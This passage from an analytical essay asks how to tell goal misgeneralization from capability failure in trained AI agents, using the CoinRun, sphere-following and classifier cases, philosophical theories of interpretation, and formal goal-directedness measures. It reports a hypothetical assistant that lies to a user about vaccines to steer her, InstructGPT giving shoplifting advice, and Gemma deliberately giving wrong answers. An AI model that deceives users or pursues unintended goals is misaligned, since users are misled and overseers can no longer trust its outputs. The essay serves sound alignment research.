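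The method also needs internal states for its variables to stand for, so philosophers generally think that behaviorists cannot use it. Schlosser argues that they can if their definitions refer to whatever inside a person produces a disposition, just as a glass's molecular structure makes it fragile. Either way, a joint definition involves a claim about what is inside the agent, but Langosco, Shah and their colleagues wanted definitions they could apply without looking inside.

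Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things but more likely to fit none. The same trade-off applies to the corridor. Adding the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true removes the second row of the table, but that row is the correct one if the agent believes the coin is in cell 5.

### An unnecessary question and some snow

The Gopher language model's question "What's 6?" has the same possible explanations as the walk to cell 5. The model's instructions were to give the value of the expression once it knew the values of all the variables. Since 6 + 2 has no variables, the model should have answered at once. Shah and colleagues attribute to it the goal of asking at least one question first. But it may have mistaken 6 for the name of an unknown, which would make the question sensible and the error one of belief. Or it may have wanted to answer as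 soon as it could but been unable to tell that it already had the information it needed.

The details of the dialogue slightly favor the goal explanation. We might expect a model that mistook 6 for an unknown to ask about 2 as well, but this model did not. The supposed inability would also have to be oddly narrow, because the model stopped asking at the right point when an expression had one unknown or three. But the goal of asking a question does not explain why the model asked that particular question. In all ten sample dialogues in the prompt, the computer began by asking about a symbol in the expression, and the model may have continued the pattern. Shah and colleagues would not regard this as a rival explanation, since in their sense a model that reliably continues the pattern has the goal.

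Image classifiers are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues suggest that several of their well-known failures are cases of goal misgeneralization. One classifier, trained to recognize malignant skin lesions, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but the researchers had deliberately trained it only on wolves photographed in snow, and it called any animal in snow a wolf. A third was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goals as detecting rulers, snow and the hospital.

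The retained capability listed for each of these classifiers is "image feature detection". It is hard to think of a working classifier without it, so requiring the model to keep its capabilities excludes very little here. The classifier's output doesn't help much either, because labeling a husky in the snow as a wolf is a success at detecting snow and a failure at detecting wolves. The CoinRun agent's behavior gives more evidence of competence, since jumping over a saw is useful whether the agent's goal is the coin or the far wall. This doesn't refute premise 2, because the jump counts as skill only if the candidate goals require the agent to survive, but an observer can sometimes judge competence against a range of goals without choosing one. A classifier that gives one label per picture has no intermediate steps to judge in this way.

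Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, which trains a model on labeled examples. They mention the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Researchers disagree about whether the model misclassifies these inputs because it is defective or because it uses real patterns in the data that people do not notice.

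Hadshar (2023), *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, also uses the lesion classifier, as an example of how a wrong goal can lead to a failure of capability. A system that competently predicts that tumors photographed with rulers are malignant will fail to predict actual malignancy in more varied images. Hadshar infers that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to be deployed if their capabilities fail too. This is reasonable, since a clinic would notice that the program was useless, but the diagnosis of capability failure judges competence first against one goal and then against another. The classifier is competent at detecting rulers but not malignancy, and failing to detect malignancy is simply failing at the intended goal. Its mistakes do not show whether it has lost a capability or never had it, which depends on whether someone could quickly tune it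 to recognize malignant lesions.

Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the paper by Shah and colleagues, said in an interview that Hadshar quotes that researchers can present a system in such cases as having learned the wrong goal. But she said they can't actually say it has learned a goal, since it may only be following the wrong heuristic.

### Whether there is a clear divide

Some researchers doubt that the two failures are distinct enough to be worth separating. One commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post preferred to separate them less than Hubinger did, and expected performance to rise smoothly as models get more computing power, data and capacity, with no clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives.

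Some of the experiments do show gradual change, but this is weak evidence against a divide. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, though it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. However, the score doesn't distinguish between reasons for missing the cheese. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese in six mazes out of ten and straight to the corner in the other four gets a middling score, even though it heads directly for one or the other in every run.

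An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the reader's view better. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster, but shields earn no reward and are useless once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it did so less than an agent that always preferred shields would have. They place its goal between wanting shields only while monsters are around and always wanting them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agent could have a slightly wrong goal, or it could have the right goal and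 a poor sense of when shields stop being useful. The reported behavior doesn't seem to favor either description.

Even so, a blurred boundary is a smaller problem than a circular definition. Many useful distinctions have unclear cases, and the agent that follows an anti-expert around a course of spheres is still clearly different from one that is stuck at the top of its map.

The 2025 thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* makes a more troublesome observation about feasibility, because it concerns how an agent works and not just how its scores change. The thesis accepts the split between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behavior, but does not build on it. Some of the targets its agents propose are impossible to reach. In one test game, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield. Once it has the sword, it can never reach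 a situation in which it has only the shield, although it may have been in that situation in an earlier attempt. The thesis adds a component that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a proposed target, so that the agent can reject targets it will not reach.

The component makes this estimate for the agent's current policy, so the same target may be worth pursuing for a skilled agent but not for a clumsy one. An agent that misjudges its own skill will choose the wrong targets. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the coin and knows it is in cell 1, but wrongly estimates that it cannot get there. It might give up on cell 1 and head for cell 5, as it always has. An observer who could inspect its chosen target would find cell 5 and might report a misgeneralized goal, although the agent's error was in estimating its own ability.

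## Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true

Observers usually avoid the circularity by assuming that the agent's beliefs are true and that it acts sensibly on them, then inferring its goal from its behavior. In a CoinRun test level, for example, the coin might lie halfway along with nothing at the far wall. The observer assumes that the agent believes both facts and takes the route that best serves its goal given those beliefs, then rules out every candidate goal that the agent's actual route serves badly. If the agent runs past the coin, the observer eliminates getting the coin as a goal, because an agent that wanted the coin and knew where it was would collect it. Reaching the end of the level remains a candidate.

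Few researchers state the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true, because it is built into their definitions. Shah and colleagues count behavior as consistent with a goal only if it achieves that goal well in the actual setting. An agent that wanted the coin but was mistaken about its location would fail this test even if it acted sensibly on its belief, as the mistaken agent in the corridor does. Good performance is therefore a fair test of an agent's goal only if the agent is not mistaken about its surroundings.

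Because the interpreter assumes from the start that the agent acts sensibly, any goal that isn't ruled out will be one the agent pursues well. Finding such a goal is therefore not evidence that the agent is competent. To learn anything about competence this way, the interpreter has to infer a goal from some of the behavior and check whether it predicts the rest.

### Charity

Philosophers developed the method for interpreting people. The best-known version is by Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His two unknowns are what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean. If we know only which sentences someone accepts as true, we need the meanings to work out the beliefs and the beliefs to work out the meanings. In a later essay, quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, his solution is to find "a method for holding one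 factor steady while the other is studied".

Davidson holds belief constant by having the interpreter assume that the speaker is right about most things. The interpreter takes each sentence to mean something that is true when the speaker accepts it. This is the principle of charity. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion admires the "handsome yawl", which is a similar boat with a differently placed rear mast. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you than that he has mistaken one boat for the other.

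In CoinRun, the interpreter is trying to infer a goal instead of the meaning of a word. If the agent has a clear view of the coin and runs past it, a charitable interpreter concludes that the agent sees the coin but does not want it.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, includes desires among the unknowns, which brings his problem closer to the one about trained agents. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone would find this out in practice. He proposes six constraints on the answer. One of them, the Rationalization Principle, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is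 the value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.

Another of the six is Lewis's own principle of charity, under which Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for Karl's history than simply to give him our beliefs and desires, and even to ascribe to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. A single method of learning from experience must therefore lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs given his evidence. A single set of basic values must also lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs.

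Charity about desires poses a problem for the usual reading of CoinRun, on which the agent shares all the designers' beliefs about the level but not their goal. An interpreter could instead assume that the agent shares their goal but lacks one of their beliefs. If it shared the goal and all the beliefs, its behavior would be senseless. Lewis's principle doesn't rank agreement in belief above agreement in desire, or the reverse.

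### Humanity and the intentional stance

Lewis's allowance for history resembles the principle of humanity, a rival to simple charity that Richard Grandy proposed in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, interpreters must assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires connect with one another and with reality in some way, and should ascribe the attitudes they would expect to have in the speaker's circumstances. Simple charity favors the interpretation that attributes the fewest errors to the speaker, while the principle of humanity doesn't count errors we would have made ourselves.

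Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes a strategy, the intentional stance, that applies to far more than speakers. The interpreter treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. The interpreter then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time because someone designed it to, and with predicting from physics, which we would need if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium. The intentional stance works on people, most mammals and chess computers. Dennett even applies it to clams, which will not relax their grip on their shells while they "believe" there is danger.

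Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is to assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, for example, we don't believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs are possible, but each needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool may rightly believe that he is sitting in a bar, a yard from the stool, and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett suspects that the rule would account for more than 90% of a person's beliefs, if anyone could count them. Strange or harmful desires also need a special explanation.

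On this view, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behavior. Requiring predictions gives some protection against triviality. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* objects that Lewis's two principles add nothing if the interpreter fits Karl's attitudes to his behavior, because whatever he does will then confirm them. An interpreter who has to predict what Karl will do can't adjust the attitudes afterward.

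An interpreter who follows the strategy does consider incompetence last. In the earlier paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) notes that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear or see something, or that their priorities differ from what we thought. We question their rationality only later. This is sensible with people, who have usually shown that they can reason. An interpreter who does the same with trained networks will tend to find false beliefs and odd goals where there may only be a lack of skill.

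Shah and colleagues say the intentional stance inspired their definition of a goal, but their definition leaves out beliefs. Dennett's interpreter ascribes both beliefs and desires, and can therefore ascribe a false belief when the system's history supports it.

### What the agent might believe about the coin

If we interpret the CoinRun agent by simple charity, it knows where the coin is and does not want it, so its goal has misgeneralized. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity has to consider how the agent learned to play. In training, every reward came at the right-hand end of a level, so anyone with that history would expect the next reward to come there too. On this reading, the agent wants reward and has a false but reasonable belief about how to get it.

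Whether the agent's observations would correct its false belief depends on which belief the interpreter attributes to it. If the agent believes that the coin is at the far end, seeing the coin in the middle of the level should correct it. But the agent may instead believe that reaching the end brings reward and that the coin doesn't affect it. Seeing the coin wouldn't correct this belief, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

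The agent's behavior at the wall counts somewhat against this second belief. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the wall. In the screenshot from Armstrong and colleagues, the level continues and the agent keeps jumping. A person who had expected a reward there would soon suspect a mistake and go back to try the coin. An interpreter can keep the humanity reading by adding that the agent can't revise its beliefs in the middle of a level, but that is a claim about the agent's competence.

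Dennett's rule gives no single answer because it tells the interpreter to ascribe true beliefs that are relevant to the agent's interests, which requires already having some idea of those interests. If the agent wants the coin, it ought to know where the coin is, but if it wants to reach the wall, it need not have any belief about the coin. Dennett says that the rules for beliefs and desires interact. Starting from the agent's purpose, which is to get coins, doesn't settle the matter either, since the interpreter can still explain its behavior by a false belief about what brings reward or by an odd desire for walls. Both explanations need a special history, and the same history, 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, is enough for either.

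Making the coin invisible, as Shah and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, because the agent would ignore the coin under either one. It would be more useful to tell the agent that its usual route isn't working and see whether it changes course.

### Following a misleading partner

The agent that visits colored spheres does get this information. Another team had trained it to learn from others in its environment, and Shah and colleagues used it rather than setting out to build a case of goal misgeneralization. The correct order of the spheres changes from one episode to the next, so the agent has to discover it by trial and error or by watching someone who knows it. In training, the partner that shows the order may disappear partway through an episode, leaving the agent to continue from memory. The agent gets no reward for merely following the partner, although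 training also teaches the network to predict the partner's position relative to the agent.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 meters square with five spheres and obstacles. Across 100 runs, the agent kept following the anti-expert, which never disappeared.

At the start of an episode, the principles lead to different interpretations, as they do for CoinRun. Simple charity assumes that the agent knows, as the experimenters do, that the partner is unreliable. If so, following the partner shows that the agent wants to follow. Under the principle of humanity, the agent has good reason to trust the partner, because partners were always right in training, so it may still want to visit the spheres in the correct order. Shah and colleagues' description of ideal behavior allows for this trust. In their illustration, a well-behaved agent follows the anti-expert partner to the first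 two spheres, receives a penalty at the second, and only then stops following and searches for the correct order.

The real agent observes its penalties, so it has the evidence that the CoinRun agent lacked, but it keeps following its partner. By Dennett's rule, an agent that wants reward should now believe that the partner's order is wrong. The principle of humanity leads to the same conclusion after more penalties. We might blame the first penalty on our own clumsiness, but most of us would stop trusting the partner after a long series of them. Interpreters who disagree about CoinRun can therefore agree that this agent is pursuing something other than the intended goal, such as staying with its partner. Its situation is like that of the companion with good eyesight and a clear view of the boat.

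But the agent may observe the penalties without being able to use them. Partners never visited a wrong sphere in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty is a reason to distrust a partner. It might want reward but be unable to draw that conclusion. Shah and colleagues say that it would be "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realize that it is visiting the wrong locations. Under their definition, a model whose goal has misgeneralized must be capable of the intended goal, so applying the definition requires knowing whether this particular network could realize this. Ignorance is a poor explanation because the agent can see its rewards, but the interpreter still has to choose between a wrong goal and a missing skill.

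Shah and colleagues can stipulate that the assistant in their story about Alice's social life knows she prefers video calls. In the dialogue they imagine, Alice asks for a video call and the assistant urges her to go to the restaurant anyway. When she says she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people can't get COVID-19. An assistant that had only missed the news would have no reason to argue once she had said what she wanted. Shah and colleagues describe the assistant as lying about the vaccine, although the dialogue alone would also fit an assistant that believed what it told her.

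### Fixing the goal first

An interpreter can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs, as Hempel did with the man who is trying to tell the truth. We often interpret animals this way. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We predict that it will go to the cheese, because we know that mice want to eat and to avoid danger. If it ran toward the cat, we would be more likely to think that it had not noticed the cat than that it wanted to be eaten.

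Like Hempel, Dennett recognizes that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other. He says the circularity is "no accident" and names three things we can base the ascriptions on: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. He thinks these would be enough even for unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. Once we had worked out what was dangerous and what was useful to them, we could estimate their goals and then start ascribing beliefs.

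Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the method using beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often predict the third. With animals, we can usually assume the desires are what biologists call the four Fs (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and infer beliefs from actions. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. Its goal is fairly clear, but it could be trying to make its owner believe something or could have just learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps trying the same thing, it has probably learned a habit.

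In CoinRun, this method gives the opposite result from charity. If the interpreter assumes that the agent wants the coin, every failure has to come from a false belief or a lack of skill, and goal misgeneralization can't occur. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true instead rules out false belief as the cause of any failure. Either assumption decides in advance what the experiment was meant to test, so the interpreter needs an independent reason for making it.

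With mice, our knowledge of their needs provides one. With a trained agent, the obvious substitute is the reward it was trained on, but the point of the diagnosis is that an agent may end up with a different goal. Smith and colleagues consider whether a language model's goal might be to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training lowers. They find this too abstract to be a psychological drive. In a sense, every animal's goal is to maximize its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly its success in passing on genes through itself and its relatives, but animals don't think about that.

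### Why language models leave both open

Smith and colleagues argue that with language models we are often missing two parts of the triad. Researchers disagree about what drives these models have, if any. The models' beliefs also depend much more on context than a person's or an animal's, since the wording of a prompt can change what a model seems to believe or lead it to play a role. In ordinary conversation, a model only produces text. The best evidence that a person is insincere is an action that contradicts what they say, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement, if either, it believes. Smith and colleagues think that models working as agents, for example on software, may be easier to interpret because they do more than talk.

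In one of their cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a multiple-choice question about how a virus might evade the immune system. The user said that a correct answer would help in building a biological weapon and a wrong one would make the project fail, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would presumably not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was inclined both to refuse and to follow the format instruction, and that the wrong letter was a compromise. But they also consider that it may have "wanted" to deceive and been unable to stop itself from adding a disclaimer, which would make this a failure of capability. It is also hard to know whether Gemma believed the scenario.

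Even what training rewarded can be unclear. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI fine-tuned this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The model may have learned the goal of being informative, which would have worked well in training because most of the questions were probably innocuous. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If they would have preferred the advice on stealing, the model was doing what training had rewarded. One of the model's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

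### True beliefs after a distribution shift

Assuming that an agent's beliefs are true is least safe under distribution shift. Dennett justifies treating creatures as well designed by arguing that natural selection leads them to respond appropriately to at least some of the more common kinds of events in their environment. Training gives a similar reason to expect an agent to respond well to the situations it trained on, but CoinRun training never included a coin in the middle of the level. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about Dennett's idea, makes the related point that extending an account of an agent's beliefs and desires to new kinds of situations requires further assumptions about how the agent works inside and what sorts of solutions its training tends to produce.

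The experimenters also choose each shift to break a regularity that held throughout training, so the beliefs that matter in the test are the ones most likely to be false. Dennett suspects that nine-tenths of people's beliefs are true. Even if the same holds for the CoinRun agent, that gives little reason to think its belief about what brings reward is true.

Davidson denies that charity is an optional assumption that might lead us into massive error. He argues that until we have matched a speaker's sentences with conditions in the world, we have not identified any beliefs for the speaker to be wrong about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view implies that a person's beliefs about the world could not all be false. An observer who supposes that a new setting has made all of an agent's beliefs false therefore has no grounds left for ascribing beliefs or a goal to it.

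The agent whose view Shah and colleagues turned upside down comes close to this situation. Almost anything it might believe about where things are would be wrong, and nobody has found a goal in its behavior. But the CoinRun agent would need only one false belief, about what brings reward. It deals well with saws, enemies and chasms, so an interpreter can still credit it with plenty of true beliefs. Davidson's method explicitly allows for errors we can explain, and training on 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place would explain this one very well. His argument may show that most of an agent's beliefs must be true, but it doesn't show that the disputed one is.

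Davidson's argument may also not apply to an agent that doesn't speak, since he holds that we can't make fine distinctions between beliefs without understanding the believer's speech. Wanting to reach the wall and wanting a reward that one expects at the wall may be too close together to distinguish in an agent that only runs and jumps. Smith and colleagues think that even people's beliefs are partly indefinite. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no particular belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The CoinRun agent may similarly have no definite belief about what gives reward, in which case the two interpretations would describe it equally well.

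Lewis is more optimistic. If someone proved that two conflicting interpretations of Karl both fitted all the known constraints perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. But Lewis's interpreter knows far more than someone watching an agent in a test level, including how Karl's inner parts affect one another and what Karl would do in other circumstances.

Lewis also doubts that an interpreter should settle beliefs before desires. He sketches a version of this method, borrowing from Davidson, in which the interpreter first ascribes beliefs to Karl by charity and later infers his desires from his behavior. One of his complaints is that the method doesn't require the beliefs to help make sense of what Karl does. If Karl walks past the food on the table, an interpreter who has already decided that Karl sees it can only revise the desires ascribed to him. Lewis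 prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires together, using his behavior and his history of evidence.

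## Inferring goal and competence together

Several formal methods infer an agent's goal and skill together, much as Lewis wanted to infer Karl's beliefs and desires together. The observer lists candidate goals and specifies how an agent with each goal would behave at every level of skill, from random to faultless. The observer then compares how probable each combination of goal and skill makes the observed behavior. The observer doesn't have to settle the agent's goal first or assume that the agent pursues it well.

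### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later used for the formal version of their definition. An observer can describe any system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. Often one description predicts the system more simply. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while a desire to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. The network that picks moves for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to describe as an agent. Although it only reacts to the position on the board, a full description of its reactions would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it is simpler to say that it wants to win.

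To compare the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues combine many goals into an agent mixture and many rules into a device mixture:

p_agent(path) = sum over goals g of P(g) × p(path | g)

p_device(path) = sum over rules d of P(d) × p(path | d)

The path is the sequence of actions the observer has seen. P(g) and P(d) are the observer's prior weights for each goal and rule. If the observer initially considers the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

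The observer accounts for competence in p(path | g), the probability of the path given goal g. The observer works out the best moves for g and assumes the agent makes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since the error rate ε is unknown, the observer averages over every value from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four colored balloons, where each candidate goal was to reach one of the balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front of them. Scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit, and each point is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 11.3 as an agent and 18.2 as a device. One that ran in circles scored 37.5 as an agent and 18.0 as a device. Another took 66 steps to reach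 the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still scored better as an agent (72.0) than as a device (83.5). The method can therefore recognize a goal even when an agent pursues it rather badly.

Under the formal definition in Langosco and colleagues, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths there, p_agent is greater than p_device. They tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The candidate goals were to reach any one of the accessible cells, all equally probable beforehand, and the error rate was again open. They wrote scripts for four kinds of behavior, each from a random starting cell:

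| Behavior | Agent score | Device score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual cell | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: takes the shortest path to the usual cell after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random for 50 steps, unless it hits a route it has memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
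| Robust: takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies all four correctly, but these are easy cases because the scripts either walk perfectly or wander. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to their trained networks. The margin is also much smaller for the capability failure than for the others. Guessing each of 50 moves among four directions gives a penalty of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3 points, so the device mixture predicts the wandering about as well as guessing would. The policy counts as a device only because the agent mixture does slightly worse.

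A policy that gets stuck pushing against the same wall for 50 steps would be a harder test. If a goal cell gives reward for as long as the agent is in it, this is perfect behavior for an agent whose goal is the cell where the policy is stuck. That explanation loses about 6 points for picking out one cell among 400 and about 4 more for leaving the error rate open, for a total of 10. The rule "when facing a wall, keep pushing" also fits perfectly. It loses about 10 points too under the formula Orseau and colleagues use for their devices, so the observer can't tell whether the policy has lost its skills or has that cell as its goal. Langosco and colleagues describe a slightly different device mixture, in which every fixed rule is equally probable. Under that mixture, the rule loses only about 5 points, so the policy counts as a device.

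The verbal definition requires that the agent appear to optimize some reward other than the intended one, but the formal definition also omits this condition. Suppose the designers of the balloon grid had wanted the system to reach the blue balloon within 50 steps. The system that took 66 steps would get no reward, and its path fits an agent far better than a device. The formal definition would therefore classify this as goal misgeneralization, even though the system was heading slowly for the right balloon. An observer could catch this mistake by using the agent mixture to calculate which goals the path makes probable. Langosco and colleagues give the formula, but their definition doesn't require this calculation.

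### Allowing for mistakes

Averaging over all error rates, though seemingly neutral, sometimes can't distinguish a competent agent from an incompetent one. In the corridor with five cells, the coin has moved to cell 1 and the agent walks right twice, from cell 3 to cell 5. Suppose the agent's goal is either the coin or cell 5. If the goal is cell 5, both moves were right, and the average of (1 − ε)² over all error rates ε from 0 to 1 is 1/3. If the goal is the coin, both moves were mistakes, and the average of ε² is also 1/3. The walk is therefore equally good evidence for an agent pursuing cell 5 that rarely errs and for one pursuing the coin that nearly always errs.

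The tie breaks if the observer assumes that agents err less than half the time. The averages become 7/12 and 1/12, which makes cell 5 seven times as probable as the coin. In a longer corridor, the ratio would be 2,047 to 1 after ten steps. On a grid with four directions, the observer gets a similar result without restricting the error rate. The error model spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong directions, so an agent that erred at random would rarely make steady progress toward one particular wrong cell.

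So an observer who infers goal and skill together still assumes something about competence. The assumption is weaker than interpretive charity, since it allows plenty of mistakes, but it excludes agents that are systematically bad at getting what they want. A preference for simple explanations can't replace this assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the source of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, gives the general reason. An agent that perfectly maximizes a reward behaves just like one that perfectly minimizes the opposite reward, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

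Langosco and colleagues mention another way to model mistakes, which is to train agents on each candidate reward and see how often they produce the path in question. Competence at a goal would then mean behaving as agents trained for that goal usually behave, including their mistakes. This seems closer to what people mean when they call a trained network capable, but Langosco and colleagues say the method is intractable in practice.

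### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does.

They did not want to count only optimal agents as goal-directed. For every level of success an agent could reach, they therefore consider the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) When there is a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility, or how well it serves the goal on average. The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones in this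 model, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat all mistakes alike. The score is:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the actions the system actually takes. If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse goes toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward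 the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

Now consider a mouse that always goes right. It meets the cheese half the time, so the cheese doesn't help to predict what it does, and it scores 0 for that goal. If the utility is instead 1 for ending on the right and −1 for ending on the left, the prediction approaches certainty as β grows, and the mouse scores 0.69. The same formula gives scores for some other mice:

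| Mouse | Score for the cheese | Score for the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes right is a simple version of the CoinRun agent. If the cheese had always been on the right during training, the mouse would have scored 0.69 in training for both goals, reaching the cheese and going right. Putting the cheese on a random side makes the two scores differ, and the observer can see that the mouse is skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

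The last row is awkward because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly for it as one that always seeks it. This happens because β can be negative, which makes the policy prefer worse actions. In the corridor, the agent that walks away from the coin to cell 5 would get the highest possible score for both the coin and cell 5. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and say it suits their purpose, which is to measure how unlikely a system's performance on a goal is to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Diagnosing goal misgeneralization would require this correction, since an agent that reliably avoids what its designers wanted is one of the worst cases.

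MEG allows for every level of skill, but it doesn't measure skill. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for policies in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though they used an optimal policy each time. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it.

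### Which goals the observer considers

Both methods need a goal class, and the choice of class can reverse the result. In another run on the balloon grid, the system headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, this path scores 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent score improved to 30.3. If the path had also earned a low reward, it would count under Langosco and colleagues' definition as a capability failure with the first goal class and as goal misgeneralization with the second. Langosco and colleagues did not include changes of goal in their own grid.

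A similar question arises about a system that turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues scored it 45.6 as an agent and 20.1 as a device, and they consider this result correct because a simple reflex explains the behavior. They note that one might be tempted to say the system wants to avoid walls, but the agent mixture's four goals did not include avoiding walls, so the comparison did not test that explanation.

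If the class of candidate goals is too narrow, competent behavior can look like incompetence. An observer who recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese would score a mouse that always goes right and a mouse that moves at random both as 0. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the variable the system's goal depends on.

If the class of utility functions is too wide, every deterministic policy looks competent. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so it is the only optimal policy for a utility function that rewards exactly those actions, as with the bottle cap. As β grows, the prediction becomes perfect and MEG reaches its maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very insightful.

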